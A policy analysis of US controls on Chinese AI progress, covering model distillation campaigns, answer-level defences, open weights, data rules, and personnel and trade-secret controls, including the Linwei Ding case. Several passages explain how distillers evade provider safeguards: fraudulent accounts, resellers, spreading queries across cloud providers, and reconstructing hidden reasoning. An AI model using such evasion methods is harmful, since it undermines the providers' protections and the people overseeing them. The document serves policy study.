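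Copying saves effort because a student that sees the teacher's solutions can skip many of the failed attempts it took to find them. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* explains that American developers have no stronger model to copy and have nearly used up the text on the internet. They increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and the training process reinforces whatever worked. This now takes more than half of their compute, up from a twentieth in early 2024. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, the small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

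CNAS also describes using a teacher model to clean a dataset by finding subtle errors, or to grade the student model's own attempts during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a sum, but judging whether the student has correctly translated a whole program into another programming language takes a strong model.

The lab can also keep the answers and reuse them. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024. They translated the answers, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

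The copying step takes remarkably little compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a student with 32 billion parameters needs

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ operations.

That is less than a ten-thousandth of the compute for a GPT-4-class training run. One server with eight H200s, running at 40 percent of its top speed, could do that much computation in about three days.

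The student has to be a decent model already, though, and a small student learns less. Epoch AI compares R1 with several Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. AIME is a mathematics competition, MATH is a set of mostly easier problems, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
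| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Small student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but well under half of its score on AIME. An adversary who wants one fairly narrow skill can therefore copy it cheaply, but copying everything the teacher can do is much harder.

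### The evidence against Chinese labs

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the labs went through resellers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

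The White House made the same accusation in a memo of 23 April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He also said that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). Kratsios conceded in the memo that models made this way don't reproduce the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes this, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

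On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory, AA26-251A, which names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the name Zhipu uses abroad). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the advisory's claim that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports that the agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. The agencies also say that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of the data it got by distillation.

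Two days later Anthropic published much larger figures. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that operators linked to Alibaba made more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, through over 3,500 accounts. That is about 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with fewer than 700 in the February cases. Such heavy use should be easier to notice, yet the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' questions to Claude without telling the customers.

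China's Commerce Ministry said the American accusation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, The Straits Times reports.

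Most of the numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and wants Congress to outlaw large-scale distillation. Nobody outside the company can check how it traced the accounts. But Reuters found independent evidence of the practice in more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, some of which describe it openly. The dispute is mainly about scale and whether the labs did anything wrong.

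The legal case against distillation is weaker than the rhetoric about it. Reuters says distillation is not illegal, and Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the American companies treated the campaigns as a breach of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract. LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that "theft" isn't an accurate description. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions against firms whose distillation amounts to intellectual-property theft. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plans would frighten the Chinese labs, and the Alibaba campaign began within weeks of the White House memo.

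### How much of the American lead distillation recovers

The best-known estimate, from the Institute for Progress, is that distillation recovers about half of a 13-month American lead. As ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains, the institute starts with a 16-fold American advantage in compute, which compares only the leading labs and includes the compute that Chinese labs rent abroad. It converts that advantage into months based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past. It then uses experiments such as the R1 distillations to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 months of the lead.

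80,000 Hours says this is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The factor of four follows from the method, because half of a lead of four doublings is two doublings.

The result is close to the observed lag: 13 months minus 6.5 leaves 6.5, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. But this agreement supports the estimate only if nothing else closes the gap, and Chinese labs also learn from published research and hire good people. The lag is uncertain too, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months before release. ChinaTalk's author adds two months for this. If the true lag is nine months, distillation and everything else together close only four of the 13 months.

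The estimate is also sensitive to the compute ratio. If American labs had seven times as much compute rather than 16, the expected lead would be

13 × ln 7 ÷ ln 16 ≈ 9 months,

and an observed lag of seven months would leave two for distillation to explain. Seven to one is the ratio of all the chips in the two countries, so 16 is probably the better figure for the leading labs, but the difference shows how much depends on it.

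The R1 experiments are also an unreliable guide to what a lab gains by copying Claude. DeepSeek had unlimited access to R1 and could see all of its reasoning, while a lab that copies Claude gets only what Anthropic shows or fails to hide. CNAS says that measuring the effect of distillation directly would mean training a Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Even then, analysts would need data that only the Chinese labs have.

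Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the compute a lab needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. This is consistent with a factor of four, but the estimate relies partly on the same R1 experiments, so it isn't really independent. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told the Hindustan Times that without distillation the gap could almost double.

Others think all of this is exaggerated. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from frontier models greatly help to start a student model's reasoning, but denies that they are the main reason for Chinese progress. Chan, in written testimony for the House Select Committee on the CCP, said that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese labs have made genuine innovations. The size of a campaign can also be misleading. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million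 exchanges in February's report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, but Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that labs often use many tokens to process existing data and get only a few good ones for training.

In July, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not use distillation to improve its models, and he acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. This suggests that distillation does help companies keep up, though one company's experience can't show how much.

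### What distillation still depends on

Anthropic is only partly right to argue that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because extracting capabilities at scale takes advanced chips. The teacher model runs on American chips, so distillation spares the student's developer some compute, and the copying itself can take very little. The developer needs its own chips mainly to build a good student beforehand and to train it further afterwards. Epoch AI notes that reasoning well across many kinds of task usually still requires large-scale reinforcement learning, which the developer has to do itself.

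Another reason chip controls keep their effect is that distillation, if it works like a fourfold increase in chips, multiplies whatever chips a lab has. A lab with 100,000 chips would then perform like one with 400,000. If the government cut its supply to 50,000, it would perform like one with 200,000. The lab would lose half its effective compute, just as it would without distillation. By the Institute for Progress's figures, that would set it back about three months in either case. So distillation offsets part of the American advantage without making a further cut in chips less useful.

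An adversary who only wants to reach a fixed level of capability, such as being able to break into company networks, needs perhaps a quarter as many chips as before, so a leak that used to be too small may now be enough.

Distillation also depends on having a better model to copy. LatePost, a Chinese tech blog, paraphrased Zhang as saying that it lets a company keep closing the gap with the frontier but makes it "difficult to truly surpass" it. ChinaTalk concludes that if American labs held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of fresh material, and the gap between them might hardly change.

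Distillation also requires continued access, and in this respect it is more like renting chips than stealing weights. Cutting off access doesn't remove the skills a student has already learned, but it keeps the lab from copying later improvements in the teacher, so a late defence is still worth having.

### Controls on a model's answers

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for patterns of use that suggest distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent.

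If controls stopped 99 percent of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, about 1.5 million would still get through. If those were as long as the ones in the February report, at about 9,000 to 25,000 tokens each, they would contain at least 14 billion tokens, several times the 4 billion that can distil R1. The quality of the remaining data therefore matters more than the amount. Hiding a model's reasoning makes its mathematical ability harder to copy, but it protects programming ability less because, as ChinaTalk notes, customers can still see the code and each action the model takes. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and student models learned a lot from the reconstructions.

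Developers don't see all the traffic either. CNAS explains that many customers reach Claude or GPT through cloud companies such as Amazon, which promises not to share users' requests with the model's developer. If a lab spreads its questions over several providers, each sees only some of them. The September advisory recommends that the companies share warning signs, and suggests that they give suspected distillers altered answers or quietly move them to a weaker model. An honest customer who looks suspicious could then get worse answers without knowing why.

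The Hindustan Times article says that these defences might cost Anthropic 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. The company charges for requests that its model refuses on suspicion of distillation, so failed attempts also cost the distiller money. This discourages retries, which were a weakness of account controls.

Evidence on whether the defences slow China down may come soon. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported in late November that the Chinese lag, which Mozilla had put at three to six months in September, could grow to nine. But Chinese labs were losing access to rented chips at the same time, and Zhipu reportedly delayed releases for that reason. If the gap does widen, it will be hard to tell which layer of controls caused it.

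### The directive of June 2026

The Commerce Department imposed a much blunter control on answers in its letter of 12 June, which barred foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 without a licence.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, Americans included, because it had no quick way to sort its users by nationality. A developer typically knows a customer's email address, payment card and billing address, none of which shows the customer's nationality. Business accounts are harder to sort, since one account may serve hundreds of employees of a dozen nationalities. The order ended on 30 June, and Fable was available again the next day.

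For 18 days the order blocked almost all access to two models, but only those two. Alibaba was collecting answers from Opus 4.6 and 4.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), and the letter didn't mention either. At the campaign's average rate, Alibaba would have made about 30 million exchanges while the order was in force. During the same period, honest users of Fable had no access to it.

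Nationality is also a poor way to identify who is distilling a model. A lab that already uses false accounts can presumably claim to be American, so a nationality rule needs reliable identity checks. Other layers rely on the same checks.

Narrower safeguards had more success in at least one case. Anthropic says that Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, found its defences harder to beat than expected, and turned instead to Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. Fable's defences didn't stop everyone, since the September advisory lists Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot distilled.

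### Published weights

An adversary who can accept a slightly older model can download one whose developer has published the weights, instead of distilling one. The download is lawful, so security against theft doesn't prevent it. Customer checks don't apply because there is no account, and the June letter did not affect models that other companies had already published.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that training on a few dozen examples can remove a published model's safeguards within minutes (cited in Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). By 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, and free programs let people run compressed versions of some of them on ordinary computers.

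The quality of the published models limits this route. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A capability that only the newest closed models have can't be downloaded yet.

Controls on distillation affect how soon a skill appears in models that anyone can download. When a Chinese lab learns a skill from Claude and then publishes its own model, it passes the skill on to people who could never have run a distillation campaign. CNAS adds that other Chinese developers can then distil the published model freely. A criminal in Ohio who downloads it benefits from the campaign without passing Anthropic's customer checks. Better protection of a model's answers might therefore delay his access to the skill, though it wouldn't stop him from downloading a published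 model that has it.

The government has little direct power over this route, since many of the best open-weight models come from China. Gomes doubts that any one country's restrictions can contain them. He also argues that if governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, users will move to channels that nobody monitors. He would rather build safeguards into the chips, but the millions of chips already in use don't have them, so his proposal would take years to have much effect.

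The route could also narrow without any government acting. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has recently shown signs of favouring closed releases, and that Meta has moved back and forth between open and closed ones. Even if a company stops publishing its new models, it can't withdraw those it has already published.

### Data as a layer

The answers that a distiller collects are training data, and the United States has no general control on training data. The closest rule is one from the Justice Department that took effect in April 2025. It covers deals that would give China, Russia, Iran or three other countries access to large collections of sensitive personal data about Americans. The size threshold depends on the kind of data. A collection counts as large if it has the genomes of more than 100 people, the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, or the health or financial records of more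 than 10,000 people. An American company may not sell such a collection to a Chinese firm. It may hire a Chinese supplier who would see the data, but only with security precautions.

The rule mainly protects against spying and blackmail by foreign intelligence services, which could use the data to find out which officials are in debt or where soldiers spend their evenings. It could also hinder someone who wanted to train a medical or genetic model on American patients' data. It makes almost no difference to a general language model, which learns mostly from web pages, books and code. The rule doesn't treat information lawfully available in widely distributed media as sensitive.

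Public text is nearly impossible to restrict. Chinese developers can read the same web pages as American ones and have had years to save copies. Authors and media companies are suing American developers for training on their work, which suggests that even the owners of published data can't easily keep it out of a model. A barrier that an adversary is certain to pass adds no protection, because it multiplies the chance of getting past all the barriers by 1.

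Some data is scarce, though. Developers pay experts to write difficult problems and solutions, and they buy practice environments where a model can learn a task by trial and error. CNAS says China's industry for supplying such material is relatively undeveloped. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a former ByteDance researcher said some labs distil from Claude partly because they are short of good data and chips.

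A control on this kind of data could have some effect, but resale and copying from models' answers would weaken it. ChinaTalk reports that suppliers often sell the same datasets and environments more widely, and at far lower prices, a few months after the leading labs buy them. A government could forbid those sales to Chinese buyers, but a model's answers would still reflect the data it learned from, so a lab that couldn't buy an expert's solutions could ask Claude for similar ones. Some resellers of Claude even sell their users' questions and answers as training data. A control on expert data would therefore work only as well as the controls on models' answers.

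China also has data that American rules cannot control. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, the commission that advises Congress on China, argues that Chinese factories will produce large amounts of proprietary industrial data as they use open models. Open models reduce the compute this takes, so the paper warns that China may gain an advantage in manufacturing even if controls on training compute succeed.

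## Controls on people and know-how

A lab that can't buy an expert's written solutions, or get similar ones out of Claude, can try to hire the expert. Someone who changes jobs can take along files, such as source code or chip designs, as well as explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is whatever the person can state from memory, for instance that one mix of training data works better than another. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and can't fully put into words. An engineer who has run dozens of large training jobs may see from the shape of a graph that a run is about to fail, but probably couldn't write instructions that would teach a newcomer to see it.

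The US government has three main legal instruments for keeping these things from a foreign adversary. All of them are older than ChatGPT.

| Instrument | Files | Explicit knowledge | Practised skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed-export rule | Covered if export-controlled | Covered if export-controlled | Covered only where teaching it reveals controlled technology |
| Visa screening | Keeps some people away from them | Keeps some people away from it | Keeps some people from learning it in America |
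| Trade-secret law | Covered if the owner kept them secret | Covered in principle, but hard to prove | Not covered |

### How the deemed-export rule works

Suppose an American chip design company wants to hire a Chinese engineer in California on a work visa. Showing him controlled technology would count as exporting it to China, so the company has to find out whether it needs a licence.

The deemed export rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* covers sharing "technology" or source code, the code that programmers write, with a foreign person in the United States. It does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Letting a foreign employee use a finished program is therefore not a deemed export, though showing them its source code may be.

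The company then checks whether the export rules cover the information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains that they don't cover published information, apart from some encryption code. They also exclude the results of fundamental research, which the bureau's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons, though they may let a sponsor check the paper for the sponsor's secrets or delay it briefly to file a patent. The exclusion applies only to the results of the research, so a professor who gives a foreign student controlled chip technology to use in an experiment may still need a licence.

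Whether the rule applies also depends on the person's legal status. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*, it doesn't apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents (people with a green card). The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* adds "protected individuals" under immigration law, a category that includes refugees. For everyone else, the rule goes by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in Beijing and later became a Canadian citizen is normally treated as Canadian. If a person's status is unclear, BIS looks at family, professional and financial ties.

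Finally, the company asks whether it would need a licence to send the technology to that country. If so, it needs one before showing the technology to the engineer. Similar rules apply when a company abroad shares American technology with an employee from a third country.

Most AI know-how falls outside the controls at this last step. BIS controls much of the technology for designing and making advanced chips, but its list mostly leaves out methods for training language models. In November, BIS also removed the entry for model weights. A developer's notes on how to mix training data are not fundamental research if the developer keeps them secret, but it can still usually show them to a Chinese employee without a licence.

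The rule doesn't cover published AI research, whoever reads it. This holds even when American scientists work with an institution on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the list's licensing requirements can't apply to a collaboration that stays within fundamental research.

### Visa screening

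A visa officer can keep a person out of the laboratory in the first place. This matters most for tacit knowledge, because someone who never works alongside American researchers can't learn their skills by practice.

The main instrument is *Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020), which bars some Chinese nationals from entering the United States to study or do research on an F visa (for students) or a J visa (for exchange visitors). It applies to those who have studied at, worked for or received money from an organisation that supports "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology to strengthen its armed forces. Undergraduates, permanent residents and the spouses of Americans are exempt, as is anyone whose field would not help that policy. The proclamation stays in force until a president ends it.

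The proclamation was still in force in June 2026, when the Defense Department published a new list of 188 "Chinese military companies". It never specified which organisations it meant, and in *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials*, Chodorow Law Offices expects the list to be used to identify them. Alibaba and Baidu are both on the list, and Alibaba has sued. A former Alibaba engineer who applies for a doctorate at Stanford may therefore be denied a visa. If an American AI company offers him a job, he can apply for a work visa, which the proclamation doesn't cover. So the screening is strictest at universities, which publish most of their findings, and doesn't apply to most foreign staff at the companies with the valuable secrets.

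The proclamation has led to about 1,000 visas being revoked, according to Time. That number leaves out people whose applications failed or who never applied.

Student numbers have fallen much further for other reasons. Sing Tao Headline's *美拒發簽證10年新高華留學生大減34% 官媒抨國安為名搞限制* (2026) reports that Chinese students received about 40,000 F-1 visas between May and August 2025, down 34 percent from 61,000 in the same months of 2024. The proclamation can't be the main cause, because it doesn't apply to Indian students, whose visas fell by 62 percent. The Association of American Universities' *Policy actions against international students* reports that new international enrolment fell by 17 percent for 2025–26, with a 12 percent fall among graduate students. General immigration policy evidently keeps out far more future researchers than security screening does, regardless of whether they have any link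 to the Chinese military.

### Trade-secret law

Trade-secret law applies to everyone, including American citizens. Under Section 1832 of the federal criminal code, stealing a trade secret for commercial gain carries up to ten years in prison for each count. Section 1831, on economic espionage, carries up to 15 years, but prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or someone acting for it.

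Under both sections, the information must be valuable because other people don't have it, and the owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A trade secret can be in somebody's memory, but it is much easier to prove that he copied a document than that he remembered a number. General skill doesn't qualify as a trade secret, so an engineer who learned at Google how to keep thousands of chips running may do the same for his next employer.

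### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, came to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019, where he worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he became a permanent resident in 2021. Neither the deemed-export rule nor Proclamation 10043 therefore applied to him when he began copying Google's files a year later.

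Ding made the first upload to his personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022. According to the indictment, as summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he copied text from Google's source files into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those. Google had software to detect confidential data leaving the company, but it missed the PDFs.

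The files described hardware and software for training models rather than any particular model. They covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a network card it designed, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. At the trial they presented evidence of more than 2,000 pages of secrets.

About three weeks after the first upload, a Chinese start-up called Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer. He spent almost five months in China that winter and took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu, while still working for Google. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found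 Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

Google seems to have noticed nothing until December 2023, more than 18 months after the first upload, when Ding moved more files to a second personal account. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* gives the indictment's account of what followed. Ding told a Google investigator that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement on 8 December that he had deleted his copies, and resigned on 26 December. Google learned only after his resignation that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing in November. Security footage showed that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance while Ding was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was booked to fly to Beijing, and found the files in an online account.

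In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Some of the strongest evidence on that point dated from later, when Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai in late 2023 and wrote that he wanted to help China match the international level in computing infrastructure.

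On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint reports an additional fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports $2,500. The prison term was longer than usual, as the standard range was zero to six months according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

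Both sides have appealed. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) notes that the Justice Department wants the espionage counts reinstated, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is contesting his conviction.

### What the prosecution could protect

The FBI may have kept the files out of China with a day to spare. But the files had been in an online account for more than a year, including the months Ding spent in China, and finding them in the account doesn't establish whether he had shown them to anyone. His lawyer told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell them (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026)). Prosecutors could win the theft counts without proving that he had done any of these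 things. The case is therefore good evidence that an insider could copy Google's secrets for a year, but it does little to show that any Chinese lab gained from them.

The prosecution also couldn't take back what Ding had learned at Google. A Zhisuan document advertised "experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform", and trade-secret law doesn't cover experience as such. His lawyers say he will never again hold a position of trust at a technology company and may have to leave the United States. If the government deports him to China, he will take that experience to the country it was trying to keep Google's technology from.

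A prison sentence can still deter other thieves, and Chhabria gave deterrence as one of his reasons for insisting on prison. It is hard to know how much a year in prison would deter someone, given the possible gains. The indictment alleges that potential investors in Rongshu heard that Ding owned 20 percent of the company.

On 19 October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Chinese venture firm MiraclePlus and three of MiraclePlus's affiliates. The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan its first capital in return for a share of the company. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. MiraclePlus may lose its American assets and some of its banking, so other investors now have a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from. The sanctions can do little to Zhisuan, which Ding's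 lawyers say is defunct.

A company can also sue, and a civil court can act against the firm that would use the secrets. In 2017 Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, sued Uber, alleging that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to found a start-up, which Uber then bought. While the case was pending, the judge ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from work on lidar, the laser sensors that the files described. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information. The order and the settlement protected Waymo better than a prison sentence could have, but only because an American court had power over Uber, and Waymo would have had much less leverage over a start-up in Shanghai.

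### Where AI researchers train and work

MacroPolo, a think tank that used to track AI talent, studied researchers whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these researchers, the share with first degrees from China rose from 29 percent in 2019 to 47 percent in 2022, the share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 percent, and the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 percent.

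These numbers are four years old and leave out people at AI companies who no longer publish. 80,000 Hours now says that over half of top AI researchers have first degrees from China and that a growing number stay there to work, but it doesn't give a source.

The United States still depends on AI researchers who trained elsewhere. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites MacroPolo's finding that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the country trained abroad. The paper also reports that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born.

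DeepSeek has depended much less on foreign training. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in the Hoover Institution study *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of more than 200 people who wrote the company's five main papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. American visa screening could have affected only that quarter. Author lists don't show who had the important ideas, so that quarter may have contributed more or less than its size suggests.

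The United States has also driven some scientists away. Time reports that prosecutors charged more than two dozen academics under the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from 2018 to 2022. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Most people who think about leaving don't go, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer the survey.

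In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) found that between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to enrol in an American doctoral programme. Those who did enrol became 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. Both the students who went elsewhere and the graduates who left shifted towards other English-speaking countries, so China did not gain everyone America lost. The study can't isolate the effect of the China Initiative, because relations between the two countries were worsening in many ways at the same time.

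### Whether personnel controls close a route

Training a rival model takes skilled researchers, so a barrier to getting them would affect every route to that goal. But China already has such researchers, and if it is almost certain to find enough of them, the barrier adds almost no protection. In a country with few AI researchers, a handful of returning experts could matter a lot.

Personnel controls have a better chance of protecting a specific technique that only one or two companies know. Even then the protection is temporary, because researchers publish, and engineers who move between American labs take explicit knowledge with them. Once five labs know a technique, its secrecy depends on the least careful of them. The delay may still be useful, since a technique that gives its owner a six-month advantage is most valuable before anyone else has it.

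Graylin and Rosenwasser object that restrictions on foreigners hurt the defender, because foreigners build much of American AI. They are criticizing the June 2026 directive, which they say locked most of the labs' own engineers out of their flagship models. "Most" is probably too strong, because the 70 percent figure is the top of a range and many foreign-born staff have since become citizens. But the basic objection is sound. Turning away a researcher removes a possible leak but also loses everything he would have contributed, and if he goes to work in China instead, the adversary gets his skill.

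Screening by nationality also misses other insiders. Take a lab with 1,000 employees, 200 of whom are Chinese nationals without green cards. Assume that each of the 200 has a 1 in 200 chance of stealing secrets, five times the chance for everyone else. (Both rates are invented, and probably too high.) The chance that the lab has at least one thief is

1 − (0.995²⁰⁰ × 0.999⁸⁰⁰) ≈ 0.84.

If the lab dismisses all 200, the chance is

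1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

The lab would lose a fifth of its staff, nearly all of them honest, and would still be more likely than not to have a thief. The remaining 800 could include someone like Ding, a Chinese national with a green card, or Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China who worked for a research company near Los Angeles. Gong took more than 3,600 files, including technology for detecting missile launches, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The deemed-export rule did not cover him either, because he was an American citizen.

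Security officials reply that they screen only some people from China. The proclamation says that Beijing uses "some Chinese students", mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers, to collect intellectual property, and that those with links to the Chinese military are at high risk of exploitation. A 2020 White House fact sheet also describes the target as "certain" graduate-level students with ties to particular organisations. On this view, a student who depends on a Chinese military institution for money or a future job faces pressure that most foreign researchers do not. After the Ding verdict, an FBI counterintelligence official called the threat from China "increasingly severe".

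This reasonably answers the claim that screening must empty American laboratories, since 1,000 revoked visas are few compared with the tens of thousands that Chinese students receive every summer. That answer became weaker in June, when the Defense Department's list gave visa officers a reason to treat a past job at Baidu as a military link. Chodorow Law Offices points out that some of the listed companies have few or no military contracts. The proclamation also gives no estimate of how much theft it would prevent.

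The officials' argument supports checking individuals' conduct more than it supports checking their nationality. In Ding's case, the useful warning signs were an undisclosed second job, five months abroad, and hundreds of files in a private account. An employer can check any employee for all of these. It can also restrict who may open the most sensitive documents. This protects the files and some of the explicit knowledge, but people still take their skills with them when they leave.

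## What it means for layers to fail independently

Suppose an AI company vets its staff, limits who can open its most valuable files, and runs software that looks for leaks. If a dishonest employee has a 0.1 chance of getting past each barrier, the product rule gives him a 0.001 chance of getting past all three. That is correct only if the barriers fail independently, which means learning he has passed one doesn't change the chance that he passes another.

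The rule that always holds is

chance of passing both = chance of passing one × chance of passing the other, given that he passed the one.

Managers probably trust people who have been vetted and let them open more files. A thief who fools the vetters might therefore have a 0.5 chance of reaching the files instead of 0.1. His chance of passing both barriers would be 0.05, five times what it would be if the barriers were independent. If fooling the vetters guaranteed him the files, his chance of passing both would be 0.1, and the limit on access would add nothing. Multiplying the chances for three barriers also requires that the chance of passing the third be the same for someone who has passed the first two.

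Dependence can help the defender too. If opening a sensitive file makes the security team watch the employee's laptop, his chance of sneaking the file out might fall from 0.1 to 0.02. His chance of passing both barriers is then 0.002, compared with 0.01 if the barriers were independent.

### Separate owners and different designs

Barriers can belong to different organisations and use different technology and still fail together. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, complain that early writers on reliable software had "independent" teams write "independent" programs and hoped that these would fail "independently". Only the last use has a formal definition, and keeping the teams apart doesn't guarantee that their programs will fail independently.

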